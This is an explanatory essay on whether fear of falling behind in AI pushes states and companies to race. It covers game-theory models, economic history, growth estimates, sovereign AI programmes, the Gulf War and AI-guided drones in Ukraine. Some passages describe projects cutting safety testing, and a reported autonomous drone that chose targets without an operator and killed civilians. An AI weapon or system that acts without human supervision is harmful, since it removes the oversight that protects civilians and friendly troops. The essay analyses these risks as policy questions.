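# Falling behind in AI: what it costs states, and whether the fear of it makes AI less safe

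## What falling behind in AI means, and how it could lead to racing

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems that do work people do by thinking, such as reading, planning, writing software or recognising a face. Since about 2017 governments have treated it as a competition between states, above all between the United States and China. A few companies compete just as openly to build the most capable systems. When critics ask them to slow down, governments and companies both tend to answer that a country that falls behind will lose income, influence and military strength, and may never catch up. The critics worry that people who believe this will hurry for fear of being second, and that hurried projects have accidents.

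"Falling behind" can mean several different things, and the argument is stronger for some of them than for others.

### Leaders, laggards and losses

The leader is the state or company that is ahead in AI, and the laggard is the one behind. A country can lead in some areas of AI and lag in others. In 2017 the Chinese government counted itself among the world's leaders in voice and image recognition, but admitted in the same document that it was behind in core algorithms and high-end chips.

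Capability lag is how far one side's best AI systems trail the other's. Analysts usually measure it in months. If the leader releases a system in June and the other side releases one as good in December, the lag is six months. Adoption lag is how much later one country starts using a technology widely than another, and it can last decades. A country can build the best AI systems in the world and hardly use them, while its rival uses slightly worse ones in its factories, hospitals and army. In 2021, a commission warned the American government that it was "a long way from being 'AI-ready'", regardless of what American companies had invented.

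Losses can also be relative or absolute. Suppose two economies each produce 100 units, and AI lifts the leader to 130 and the laggard to 110. The laggard has lost ground relative to the leader, but its people are richer than before. If instead its exporters lose their markets and its output drops to 95, the loss is absolute. A relative loss may be bearable in trade, but it can be fatal in war because an army that has improved can still lose to one that has improved faster.

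A race is a contest in which each side speeds up because it fears the other will get ahead. Speed alone doesn't prove that a race is under way, since a company may hurry to earn customers' money even when it sees no rival. Writers on the subject use the word loosely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by specialists, has no common definition of a race, and its editors point to an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China.

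Safety margin is what stands between a project and an accident. Outsiders can look for it in four places:

- testing time, the weeks or months between the day a system first works and the day people rely on it;
- spare protection, meaning whatever a project keeps beyond the bare minimum, such as a backup crew or staff whose only job is to find faults;
- the limit on accepted risk, the level of danger at which the people in charge have undertaken not to go ahead;
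- readiness to stop, which shows when a project hits that limit and its leaders either halt or find a reason to continue.

A project can lose one of these and keep the rest. For example, a company may test for as long as before but be willing to accept more risk.

### Four claims

The argument that fear of lagging makes AI less safe consists of four claims.

1. Laggards suffer losses that they cannot soon recover.
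2. Governments and companies believe this and speed up.
3. They buy the speed with safety margin.
4. No side can slow down alone.

Opponents of a slowdown argue that falling behind in AI causes lasting losses and that no state can stop alone. People who fear accidents argue that states believe falling behind would harm them, and that this belief leads them to accept smaller safety margins. Any one of these four claims could be false even if the other three are true.

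Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an extreme case in 2024 that falling behind in AI could bring lasting losses. In a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, he wrote that a state months behind in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most or all of the thinking work that people do, might find itself "permanently left behind". The reasoning is that AI able to do AI research would improve itself, so a small lead would quickly grow into a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that other analysts expect spies to pass the leader's secrets to rivals long before that.

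A state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a disarming advantage might still attack first. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect of the technology, regardless of what it can actually do.

It is an open question whether moving faster makes AI less safe, because a government can also speed up by spending more money or training more engineers, neither of which shortens testing. Rendall and colleagues think that a race would nonetheless reduce safety, because building AGI without regard for safety is quicker and easier than building it safely. A race would leave less time for research on making AI do what its makers intend, draw staff and money away from that research, and encourage secrecy, so that fewer outsiders could spot a mistake. Miles Brundage, in the 2025 collection, says that companies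 already cut corners under commercial pressure. Aschenbrenner, however, argued that a comfortable lead makes AI safer, since the leader can use part of it to take extra precautions. And Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period of uncertainty in which states guess at each other's progress, which a faster and more open race might shorten. Both arguments depend on conditions that are hard to meet in a race. Aschenbrenner's requires the leader to be willing to give up some of its lead, and Kreps's requires rivals to show each other what they are doing.

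### What governments wrote before 2025

There is good evidence that officials held the belief, because they published it.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. The opening lines of DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) list building China's "first-mover advantage", the gain from developing or deploying a technology first, among the plan's purposes. The plan described AI as "a new focus of international competition" and observed that the major developed countries were already making it a national strategy. China was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies and applications by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan also called for risk prevention and "safe, reliable, and controllable" development,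 and for China to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025. The first major statement of the argument therefore called for both speed and caution, but did not say which should take priority if they conflicted.

Six weeks later, on 1 September 2017, President Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would become the ruler of the world. Writers on AI rivalry have repeated the remark ever since, usually without mentioning that he went on to call a monopoly undesirable and to say that Russia would share its knowledge if it came to lead. The remark did not commit Russia to any action.

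The American version came in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, told Congress and the president that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and wrote that the United States must win the competition. They asked for $40 billion in federal research money as "a modest down payment". Much of the letter concerned adoption lag, and they wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies ready for AI by 2025. They also called the rivalry a contest of values, because China uses AI for surveillance and repression. That raises the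 stakes, since losing to a state whose values one abhors is worse than losing to a friendly competitor.

In November 2024 another body that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went further. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War. The commissioners proposed long-term government contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for what those companies buy, which gives an order top priority in American defence procurement. Both measures concern speed and supply, not safety. All 12 members voted to submit the report. The commission itself said that the United States and China were "neck and neck" in emerging technologies,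 with the lead depending on the technology, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*.

These texts show that officials feared falling behind and wanted to go faster, but not that anyone cut a test short. A commission's recommendation is also not yet a policy.

### The security dilemma

The drafters on each side cited the other side's efforts as a reason for their own. The Chinese planners cited the strategies of developed countries, while Schmidt and Work cited China's ambition to overtake the United States within a decade, roughly what the Chinese plan had announced for 2030.

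Political scientists call this pattern a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither intends harm. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) draw on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 work on the dilemma and note that it is worst where nobody can tell defensive tools from offensive ones. AI fits that description well. For example, a system that a state trains to find weaknesses in its own networks, so that it can repair them, can also find weaknesses in another state's networks.

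A security dilemma can also begin when one state misreads another's aims. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every cognitive task. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's 2017 plan is compatible with this view. China certainly wanted world leadership, but the plan measured it mostly in industry, research centres and applications. Yet if Americans act on their belief in a race, China might conclude that the United States is racing and start racing too, which would make the belief true.

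### Two games with different ways out

Game theory gives us a precise way to check the claim that no side can slow down alone. In this example, two states each choose between being careful and being fast. The first number in each cell of the table is what State A gets, and the second is what State B gets. Higher numbers are better.

| | State B careful | State B fast |
|---|---|---|
| **State A careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
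| **State A fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by being fast. A does better by going fast in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both go fast and get 2 each, even though each would have got 3 if both had been careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not help, because A would do better by going fast even if it were certain that B would be careful.

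The payoff for being fast alone might fall from 4 to 2.5 if a hurried system could cause a disaster that also strikes the state that built it. A state with a careful rival would then get 3 from being careful and 2.5 from being fast, so two careful states would have no reason to change. Two fast states would have no reason to change either, since a state that slowed down alone would drop from 2 to 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

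Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will be careful. On average, care is then worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and speed is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so care is the better choice if *p* is above two-thirds. If falling behind is worse, so that being careful alone is worth 0 instead of 1, the game is still a stag hunt, but each side now needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the other will be careful.

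Abraham and colleagues work out what decides between the two games. In their model exactly one country reaches AGI first and gets a payoff *A*; the other gets *B*. If either has accelerated, both bear a cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country facing a fast one still comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Speeding up against a careful rival therefore adds 0.5 − *x* to a country's chance of coming first, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when

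(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the left side is 2. A shared cost of 1 then gives a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared cost of 3 gives a stag hunt. *B* is positive in this model, so the country that comes second also gains, by adopting what the first has built. It may still race over a relative loss alone, because only the gap between *A* and *B* counts.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a similar result based on the risk of disaster. If a disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a state whose rival has paused should pause too once the risk passes 10 per cent. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could make room for cooperation. These results depend on how leaders weigh quantities that nobody has measured.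 Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risk, but if one of them thinks the danger is trivial, it will see a prisoner's dilemma where the other sees a stag hunt. Leaders may also prefer a race to a mutual pause, and so face no dilemma, if they think disaster is very unlikely and that they would gain more from victory than they would lose from defeat.

In both tables, a state that slows down while its rival stays fast gets 1 when it could have had 2, so unilateral restraint leaves it worse off in either game once a race is on. The games differ in whether the two sides can stop together. In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty needs penalties or rewards large enough to change the payoffs, because each side would otherwise cheat even on a partner it trusted. In a stag hunt, the treaty mainly has to let each side see that the other is complying, which inspections or open channels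 between governments may largely achieve. Loud declarations that the rival will never stop are harmful in a stag hunt because they reduce the trust both sides need in order to slow down.

Finding out what the other side is doing may be the hardest part. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, observe that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets to learn what it was building.

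## The economic and social cost of lagging, from past industrial revolutions to AI

Whether a state has reason to race depends on what it would lose by coming second. Nobody can measure that loss for AI yet, but historians and economists have studied countries that were late to adopt steam engines, electricity and computers. Their work is the best available test of the claim that countries that adopt a technology late suffer losses they cannot soon recover.

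### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Many writers on great powers argue that a country rises by dominating a new, fast-growing industry, which they call a leading sector. In their view, the country's firms make the breakthroughs, hold a near-monopoly for a while, and earn profits that add to the country's power. A government that believes this will want its own companies to be first and will try to keep their secrets from leaking.

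In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology is the one that puts it to work across its whole economy, even if foreigners invented it. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, keep improving, have many uses and make other inventions more valuable. Once they have spread, they raise productivity across many industries. That spread takes decades and depends on having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a particular mill, farm or office.

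Ding tests the two views on three industrial revolutions. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, summarises the cases. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because machinery spread through many trades, helped by evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. Its hold on any single industry mattered less. In the second, the United States overtook Britain although Germany was stronger in science. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. Japanese income per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s, but computers spread more widely through American business, and Japan never caught up.

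The second case is the most instructive because Germany had nearly everything a country needs under the leading-sector view. Before 1914 it had a celebrated chemical industry and a strong system of scientific education. By Ding's count, as the New Yorker writer Chang Che reports it, American firms pioneered fewer than a third of the important innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. But Americans had a method of making parts so uniform that any one of them would fit any copy of the product. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, spread this method from one industry to the next. American firms also scaled up basic chemical processes in many industries, while Germany kept its lead in the laboratory.

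The German half of this story fits the evidence well. Germany did not pass Britain in output per worker until the 1960s, long after its chemists had become world leaders. The American half has a problem with dates. Broadberry and Irwin (2004), in *Labor Productivity in the United States and the United Kingdom*, estimated output per worker in both countries for every decade from about 1840 to 1910. Their figures, published two decades before Ding's book, fit its account of America poorly. The table sets British output per worker at 100 throughout.

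| American output per worker (Britain = 100) | 1840 | 1870 | 1890 | 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 239 | 183 | 194 | 202 |
| Services | 85 | 77 | 104 | 119 |
| Agriculture | 78 | 92 | 97 | 109 |
| Whole economy | 94 | 94 | 100 | 125 |

American factory workers already produced more than twice as much as British ones in 1840, before machine tools had spread far, and their advantage was smaller in 1910 (top row). Better manufacturing therefore doesn't explain how the United States overtook Britain. Services improved a great deal, and workers moved out of agriculture, where each produced about $168 a year in 1849, against $410 in industry and $500 in services. Agriculture's share of American workers fell from 60 per cent in 1849 to 30 per cent by 1909.

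A rough calculation gives an idea of how much that move out of agriculture was worth. If output per worker in each sector had stayed at its mid-century level and only the distribution of workers had changed, American output per worker would still have risen by about 30 per cent. In Britain, which had left the land earlier, it would have risen by about 4 per cent. Much of the overtaking may therefore have had little to do with who spread a new technology fastest. Broadberry (1998), in *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?*, similarly finds that, over a longer period, both challengers caught up mainly by shifting resources out of agriculture and improving their services.

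The evidence from services partly supports Ding, though. Broadberry and Ghosal (2003), in *Technology, Organisation and Productivity Performance in Services*, trace the American lead in services to the railways, which had to invent layers of salaried managers because no single superintendent could run hundreds of miles of track. Other businesses copied the arrangement with the help of telegraphs, telephones, typewriters, filing cabinets and calculating machines. These technologies spread more slowly in Britain, where workers were less educated and resisted the closer supervision of the modern office. Wide use and schooling therefore both mattered, but the technologies were not the ones at the centre of Ding's account, and they helped only after firms had reorganised around them.

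Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, accepts that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, but points out that people can identify a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, which is of little help to a government choosing what to support. Ding replies that researchers can get some warning from patents by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Another reviewer, David Kang, doubts that the Japanese case proves much, because Japan had far fewer people than the United States and was never likely to match its total output.

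Ding expects the United States to benefit more from AI than China will, because it is better placed to spread computer scientists and AI specialists throughout its economy. Kahl and Mitre are less sure in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They agree that being first to AGI is not enough, but note that China installs more industrial robots than any other country and is pioneering factories that run day and night without workers.

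If Ding is broadly right, falling behind does real harm, but slowly, and the remedy is to train engineers and reorganise firms. A country can do both without shortening its safety tests. His theory would be a poor guide only if AI spread quite differently from earlier technologies. In their review, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen raise the possibility that AI might do so, by replacing workers so fast, and copying itself so easily, that it drives its own adoption.

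### Late adoption and light use

Ding's evidence comes mostly from a few great powers, but economists have measured how long countries take to adopt new technologies across most of the world. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology on average 45 years after its invention. The lag was shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn attribute at least a quarter of the differences in income per person between countries to differences in adoption.

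A country can fall behind by adopting a technology late, but also by using less of it once it arrives. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) separates these two kinds of lag, using data on 25 technologies and 139 countries. If one plots telephone use in each country over time, for example, the curves have roughly the same shape. The curve is further to the right if telephones arrived ten years late, and lower if they arrived on time but only half as many people ever got one.

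Poor countries now get new technologies much sooner after rich ones than they used to, but the difference in how intensively they use them has grown. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these two changes together account for 80 per cent of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries since 1820. That number calls for a little caution because poverty also causes light use, since poor people buy fewer telephones, and separating this effect from the effect of technology on income requires assumptions.

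Countries do catch up within a given technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito's *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* puts the average speed at 4 per cent of the gap a year, which leaves half of it after about 17 years. Countries caught up three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones. The paper also finds that the ranking of countries hardly changes from one technology to another, so a country that was slow to adopt the last one will probably be slow to adopt the next. This is bad for poor countries, but it matters less for the argument about racing, because the United States and China are both large adopters, and the research gives no reason to think that a lag of a few months between them would become a lasting gap in income.

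### What five years would cost

Suppose two countries have the same income and both grow by 2 per cent a year. A new technology adds one percentage point to yearly growth, and one country adopts it five years before the other. After those five years, the leader's income has grown by 15.9 per cent (1.03⁵ = 1.159) and the laggard's by 10.4 per cent (1.02⁵ = 1.104), so the laggard is 4.8 per cent poorer than the leader.

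How the gap changes after that depends on the technology. If the extra growth continues in both countries, they grow at the same rate, and the gap stays at about 5 per cent for as long as the laggard remains five years behind. If the technology raises each country's growth for only 20 years, the leader's extra growth ends in year 20, while the laggard's continues until year 25, when the gap closes completely. By then the laggard has lost about one year's income in total, spread over 25 years. The third possibility is that growth keeps speeding up. The bottom row of the table assumes that the technology adds 1 percentage point to a country's growth in its first year of use, 1.2 points in the second, 1.4 in the third, and so on.

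| How far the laggard's income is below the leader's | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra growth continues | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extra growth lasts 20 years | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Extra growth keeps rising | 7% | 11% | 19% | 23% |

A fixed delay becomes more and more expensive only in the bottom row. Aschenbrenner's warning about being left behind for good fits only this case, and only if the rest of the economy speeds up along with AI research. Even then, the laggard in this example keeps getting richer, and loses only relative to the leader.

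Critics of the AI companies usually ask for a delay shorter than five years. If AI added one percentage point to annual growth, and a six-month pause in developing it delayed that benefit by the full six months, income would be about half a per cent lower than without the pause.

### Estimates for AI

Economists disagree greatly about how much AI will add to growth. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology economist Daron Acemoglu gave the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI will affect by the saving on that work. In his calculation, AI could help with tasks that make up about 20 per cent of the American economy. Firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all work. The cost of that work would fall by roughly 15 per cent, so productivity would rise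 by about 0.7 per cent over a decade, or 0.07 per cent a year.

Acemoglu based his estimate of savings on experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants, and he left out new scientific discoveries. Today's systems can do much longer and harder tasks, so his 20 per cent and 15 per cent figures are probably too low now. His 23 per cent figure is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how fast firms can make profitable use of AI, and the history of the typewriter and the telephone suggests that firms are slow to do this.

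The United Nations Development Programme is far more optimistic about the gains. *The Next Great Divergence* (December 2025), its report on Asia and the Pacific, puts them at around 2 percentage points of growth a year for the region. But the agency warns that countries with poor electricity, few computers and little training could miss out, and that the long period in which poorer countries caught up with richer ones might end. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gave an estimate in between in January 2026, with a possible gain of 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year for the world economy in the medium term, depending on how fast countries adopt AI.

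These figures cover different regions and rest on different assumptions, but the range is still informative. A five-year lag would cost a country about a third of one per cent of its income based on Acemoglu's figure, up to 4 per cent based on the IMF's, and about 9 per cent based on the UN's. Anyone who says a country cannot afford to fall behind is implicitly assuming a loss near the top of this range, or expecting growth to accelerate.

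There is more agreement about the gap between rich and poor countries. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti et al., 2025), an IMF working paper, models the world economy using three factors: how much of a country's work AI can do, how well prepared the country is, and whether it can get the chips and data. Growth in rich countries could rise by more than twice as much as in the poorest ones. Better preparation and access would narrow the difference, but probably not remove it. Poor countries also gain in this model, so their loss is again relative. They fall behind mainly because of the work they do and the infrastructure they lack, and a faster race between American and Chinese laboratories would not fix either problem.

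Data on AI use fit fairly well with Ding's distinction between inventing a technology and spreading it. In January 2026 Microsoft published estimates of the share of working-age people in each country who had used a generative AI tool, such as a chatbot, in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64 per cent and Singapore second with 61 per cent. The United States, home of most of the leading AI companies, came 24th with 28 per cent. The average was about 25 per cent in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 14 per cent in the "Global South". Microsoft sells AI, and it extrapolated from the devices it can observe. Its measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as someone who rebuilt a business around AI. It therefore shows whether people have started using AI much better than how intensively they use it, which is where Comin and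 Mestieri found the gap widening.

### Jobs, taxes and dependence

Politicians also warn of losses that do not show up in growth figures, such as lost jobs. If a country's exporters use worse AI than their competitors, they may lose orders and then cut jobs. But Kahl and Mitre, who want the United States to adopt AI faster, warn that AI could cause mass unemployment there. Workers can lose their jobs because their country adopted AI late or because it adopted AI early, and nobody knows yet which effect is larger.

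The tax argument is similar. Suppose a firm spends 100 on staff, and the government collects 25 of that in tax. The firm then replaces the staff with a foreign AI service that costs 40. Its profits rise by 60, and at a tax rate of 20 per cent the government collects 12, or 13 less than before. If the AI company were domestic and the whole 40 were taxable profit, the government would collect another 8. So up to 8 of the lost 13 comes from buying the service abroad, and at least 5 comes from automation, which would have happened anyway.

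Dependence on foreign suppliers is the most serious social cost. A foreign supplier can raise its prices or cut off service, by choice or on its government's orders. Its engineers also decide how a chatbot answers questions about the customer country's history and politics. Kahl and Mitre fear that poorer countries will adopt cheap Chinese systems and get surveillance, censorship and propaganda with them. They quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, who said winning means that 80 per cent of the world uses American technology. A government in Africa or Latin America might reasonably object to either outcome. Wei and Solingen think Ding pays too little attention to dependence, because a country can spread a technology widely at home and still rely on a foreign platform for all of it.

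Governments have responded with "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to give a country models, data and computers under its own control. In one of the more ambitious programmes, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 to build large models from scratch, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI. Their target was to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the best foreign models. The ministry would compare the teams about every six months and drop the weakest until two remained.

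Independence proved hard to define. In January 2026 the ministry removed Naver Cloud, one of the country's strongest technology companies, because its model contained a trained component from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so Alibaba could not have switched the component off. The ministry still counted using it as dependence. The teams also need chips, and South Korea relies on the American company Nvidia for those. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans to supply the country with more than 260,000 processors. A Korean model therefore reduces the country's dependence on foreign AI companies, but an American decision to restrict chip exports would still affect it just as much.

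Language is a better reason for the programme, since a Korean team has every incentive to get Korean right, but foreign companies have some incentive too. Microsoft reports that South Korea rose from 25th to 18th place in AI use during 2025, and credits this partly to government policy and partly to the leading American models becoming much better at Korean. A poor country whose language has few speakers, and which companies do not compete to sell to, could not count on similar improvements.

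South Korea has kept its say over the rules more cheaply, through its AI Basic Act. The act, in force since January 2026, applies to foreign companies that serve Korean users and requires the larger ones to appoint a representative in the country. South Korea would have this power even if all five teams had failed, because foreign companies do not want to lose its market.

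## The military cost of lagging, from the Gulf War to AI

The military argument for keeping up is harder to dismiss than the economic one, because falling behind a rival can be fatal in war. Its proponents often cite the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

### What decided the Gulf War

The Gulf War began on 17 January 1991 with almost six weeks of bombing, followed by a four-day ground offensive. According to *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996), 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate in its quick victory of 1967 was more than ten times higher. The most accurate published forecast of coalition casualties was three times too high, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

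Many analysts credited the coalition's victory to technology. The coalition had guided bombs, aircraft that Iraqi air defences could not stop, and tanks with thermal sights, which show warm objects through darkness and dust. Jamieson (2015) writes in *The Victor*, a US Air Force history, that the air campaign "devastated" the Iraqi forces and prepared the battlefield for victory. Some American analysts announced a "revolution in military affairs", and their view spread to countries that lacked such weapons. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), Chinese military documents on the war mention the need for better personnel, but their main lesson is based on the American idea of a revolution.

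Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, thinks technology alone cannot explain the result. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them belonged to units that fought back. The US Marines mostly drove 1960s tanks without thermal sights, and they lost fewer of these than the US Army lost of its modern tanks. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units in modern tanks had lost almost all of the hundreds of mock battles they fought against other Americans simulating an enemy with T-72s, the Soviet-designed tanks used by Iraq's elite Republican Guard.

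Biddle's explanation is that the technology made Iraqi mistakes more damaging. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground, but the Republican Guard heaped sand around them on the surface. The heaps were the only landmarks in a flat desert, and they didn't stop American shells. Iraqi lookouts also failed to warn the troops behind them. After weeks of bombing, tank crews had learned to run to their shelters when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when American ground forces arrived. On 26 February, at the Battle of 73 Easting, an American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

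The US Army and a research institute later built a minute-by-minute computer simulation of this battle. Biddle reran it, changing one or two conditions at a time.

| What changes in the simulation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly, but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get a warning, but do not dig in | about 2 |
| Iraqis dig in and get a warning | almost 50 |
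| Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
| Americans attack in a strung-out column | more than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, they destroyed more than 70 per cent of the American force, although the Americans kept all their technology. When they corrected only one, they still lost badly. An army with inferior weapons therefore has to do almost everything right, and many armies can't. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but matters much less in wars between armies of equal skill.

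The simulation covers one desert battle, and its results depend on how the programmers modelled things like visibility and aim. But the Marines' old tanks and the mock battles in the Mojave are a different kind of evidence for the same conclusion. Biddle advised the United States not to cut training to pay for new weapons. A military that cut training and testing to catch up faster in AI would be making the same mistake and would probably end up weaker.

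### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of what AI adds to a weapon, because both sides have skilled troops and use huge numbers of similar drones. The most common kind is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by radio using live video from its camera. Many carry explosives and fly into their targets. Their weak point is the radio link, which can be broken by jamming or by a hill between the pilot and the drone, often just before impact.

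The pilot flies the drone towards a target, and AI software on board then recognises the target in the camera picture and steers towards it, even if the signal is lost. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report in Le Monde, says that one such module, the TFL-1 from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, guides the drone through the last 400 to 500 metres. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* puts the price of the company's module at $50 to $100.

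The most widely quoted hit rates come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. As The Decoder reports them, AI guidance raises the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. If a drone costs $500, each hit costs about $3,300 at a hit rate of 15 per cent. With a $100 guidance module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, each hit costs $800.

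CSIS relied on dozens of interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, which are weaker evidence than a count of strikes, and manufacturers have a commercial interest in high figures. Breaking Defense, reporting on a think-tank study in March 2025, put the gain at "three- or four-fold", while a rise from 10 to 80 per cent would be eightfold. RBC-Ukraine mentions a test in which the first ten launches with the TFL-1 all hit, but the sample is small, and a module that hit 80 per cent of the time would get the same result in about one test in nine. A Ukrainian soldier whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with moving vehicles. The gain is probably real and large, but nobody has published a reliable measurement of it.

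AI guidance took time to spread. The Decoder reports that the Ukrainian armed forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about one in 200 of the roughly two million drones the country produced that year. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for longer-range ones. One of the newer types is the Hornet, which Ukraine uses against Russian supply lorries. A weapons expert quoted by Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them to any military targets they find. A Russian Telegram channel that studies Ukrainian drones puts the Hornet's success rate above 80 per cent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.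 Russian observers have no obvious reason to exaggerate this rate, but they may not see the drones that get lost on the way.

Ukraine used AI targeting to deal with the jamming of its drones. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI executive, told Euromaidan Press that Russia instead controlled its drones through fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect, and that these worked far better than AI targeting. Russia therefore got round jamming without catching up in AI targeting.

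Russia may since have caught up in drone AI as well. Dubow (2026) writes in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* that on 6 July 2026 a drone with no connection to its operator chose its own targets in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. A year earlier, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) had found that drones with this kind of software still needed an operator to identify a target. If Dubow is right, Russia was using a very autonomous weapon about a year after Ukraine began to use AI guidance widely. But the article is an opinion piece about a single attack, and these dates don't show whether Russia copied Ukraine or worked independently.

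One would expect a short lead, given how people build these weapons. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that military AI based on commercial technology would spread quickly, so the first army to use it would struggle to keep its advantage. Breaking Defense reports that Ukraine took publicly available AI models and retrained them on its own footage from the front. An enemy can start from the same models and study drones that fall without exploding. The footage is harder to get. The Hornet's software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment, which a country at peace could not easily collect.

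The drones also show why armies give up human supervision. The enemy attacks the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can work without the link is more useful. But an expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Both sides are accepting more of that risk, but they are at war, so their behaviour is weak evidence of whether countries at peace would do the same out of fear of lagging.

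### Cyber operations

Armies need computer networks to find targets and pass on orders, and AI can help break into those networks. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, counts this among the most important military uses of advanced AI. He thinks the effect depends on how evenly this capability is spread. If both sides have it, neither can trust its own equipment. When a radar fails, its crew will not know whether it broke down or was hacked. Generals who doubt that a complicated attack will go to plan are less likely to order one, and Fearon suggests that this could make war slightly less likely.

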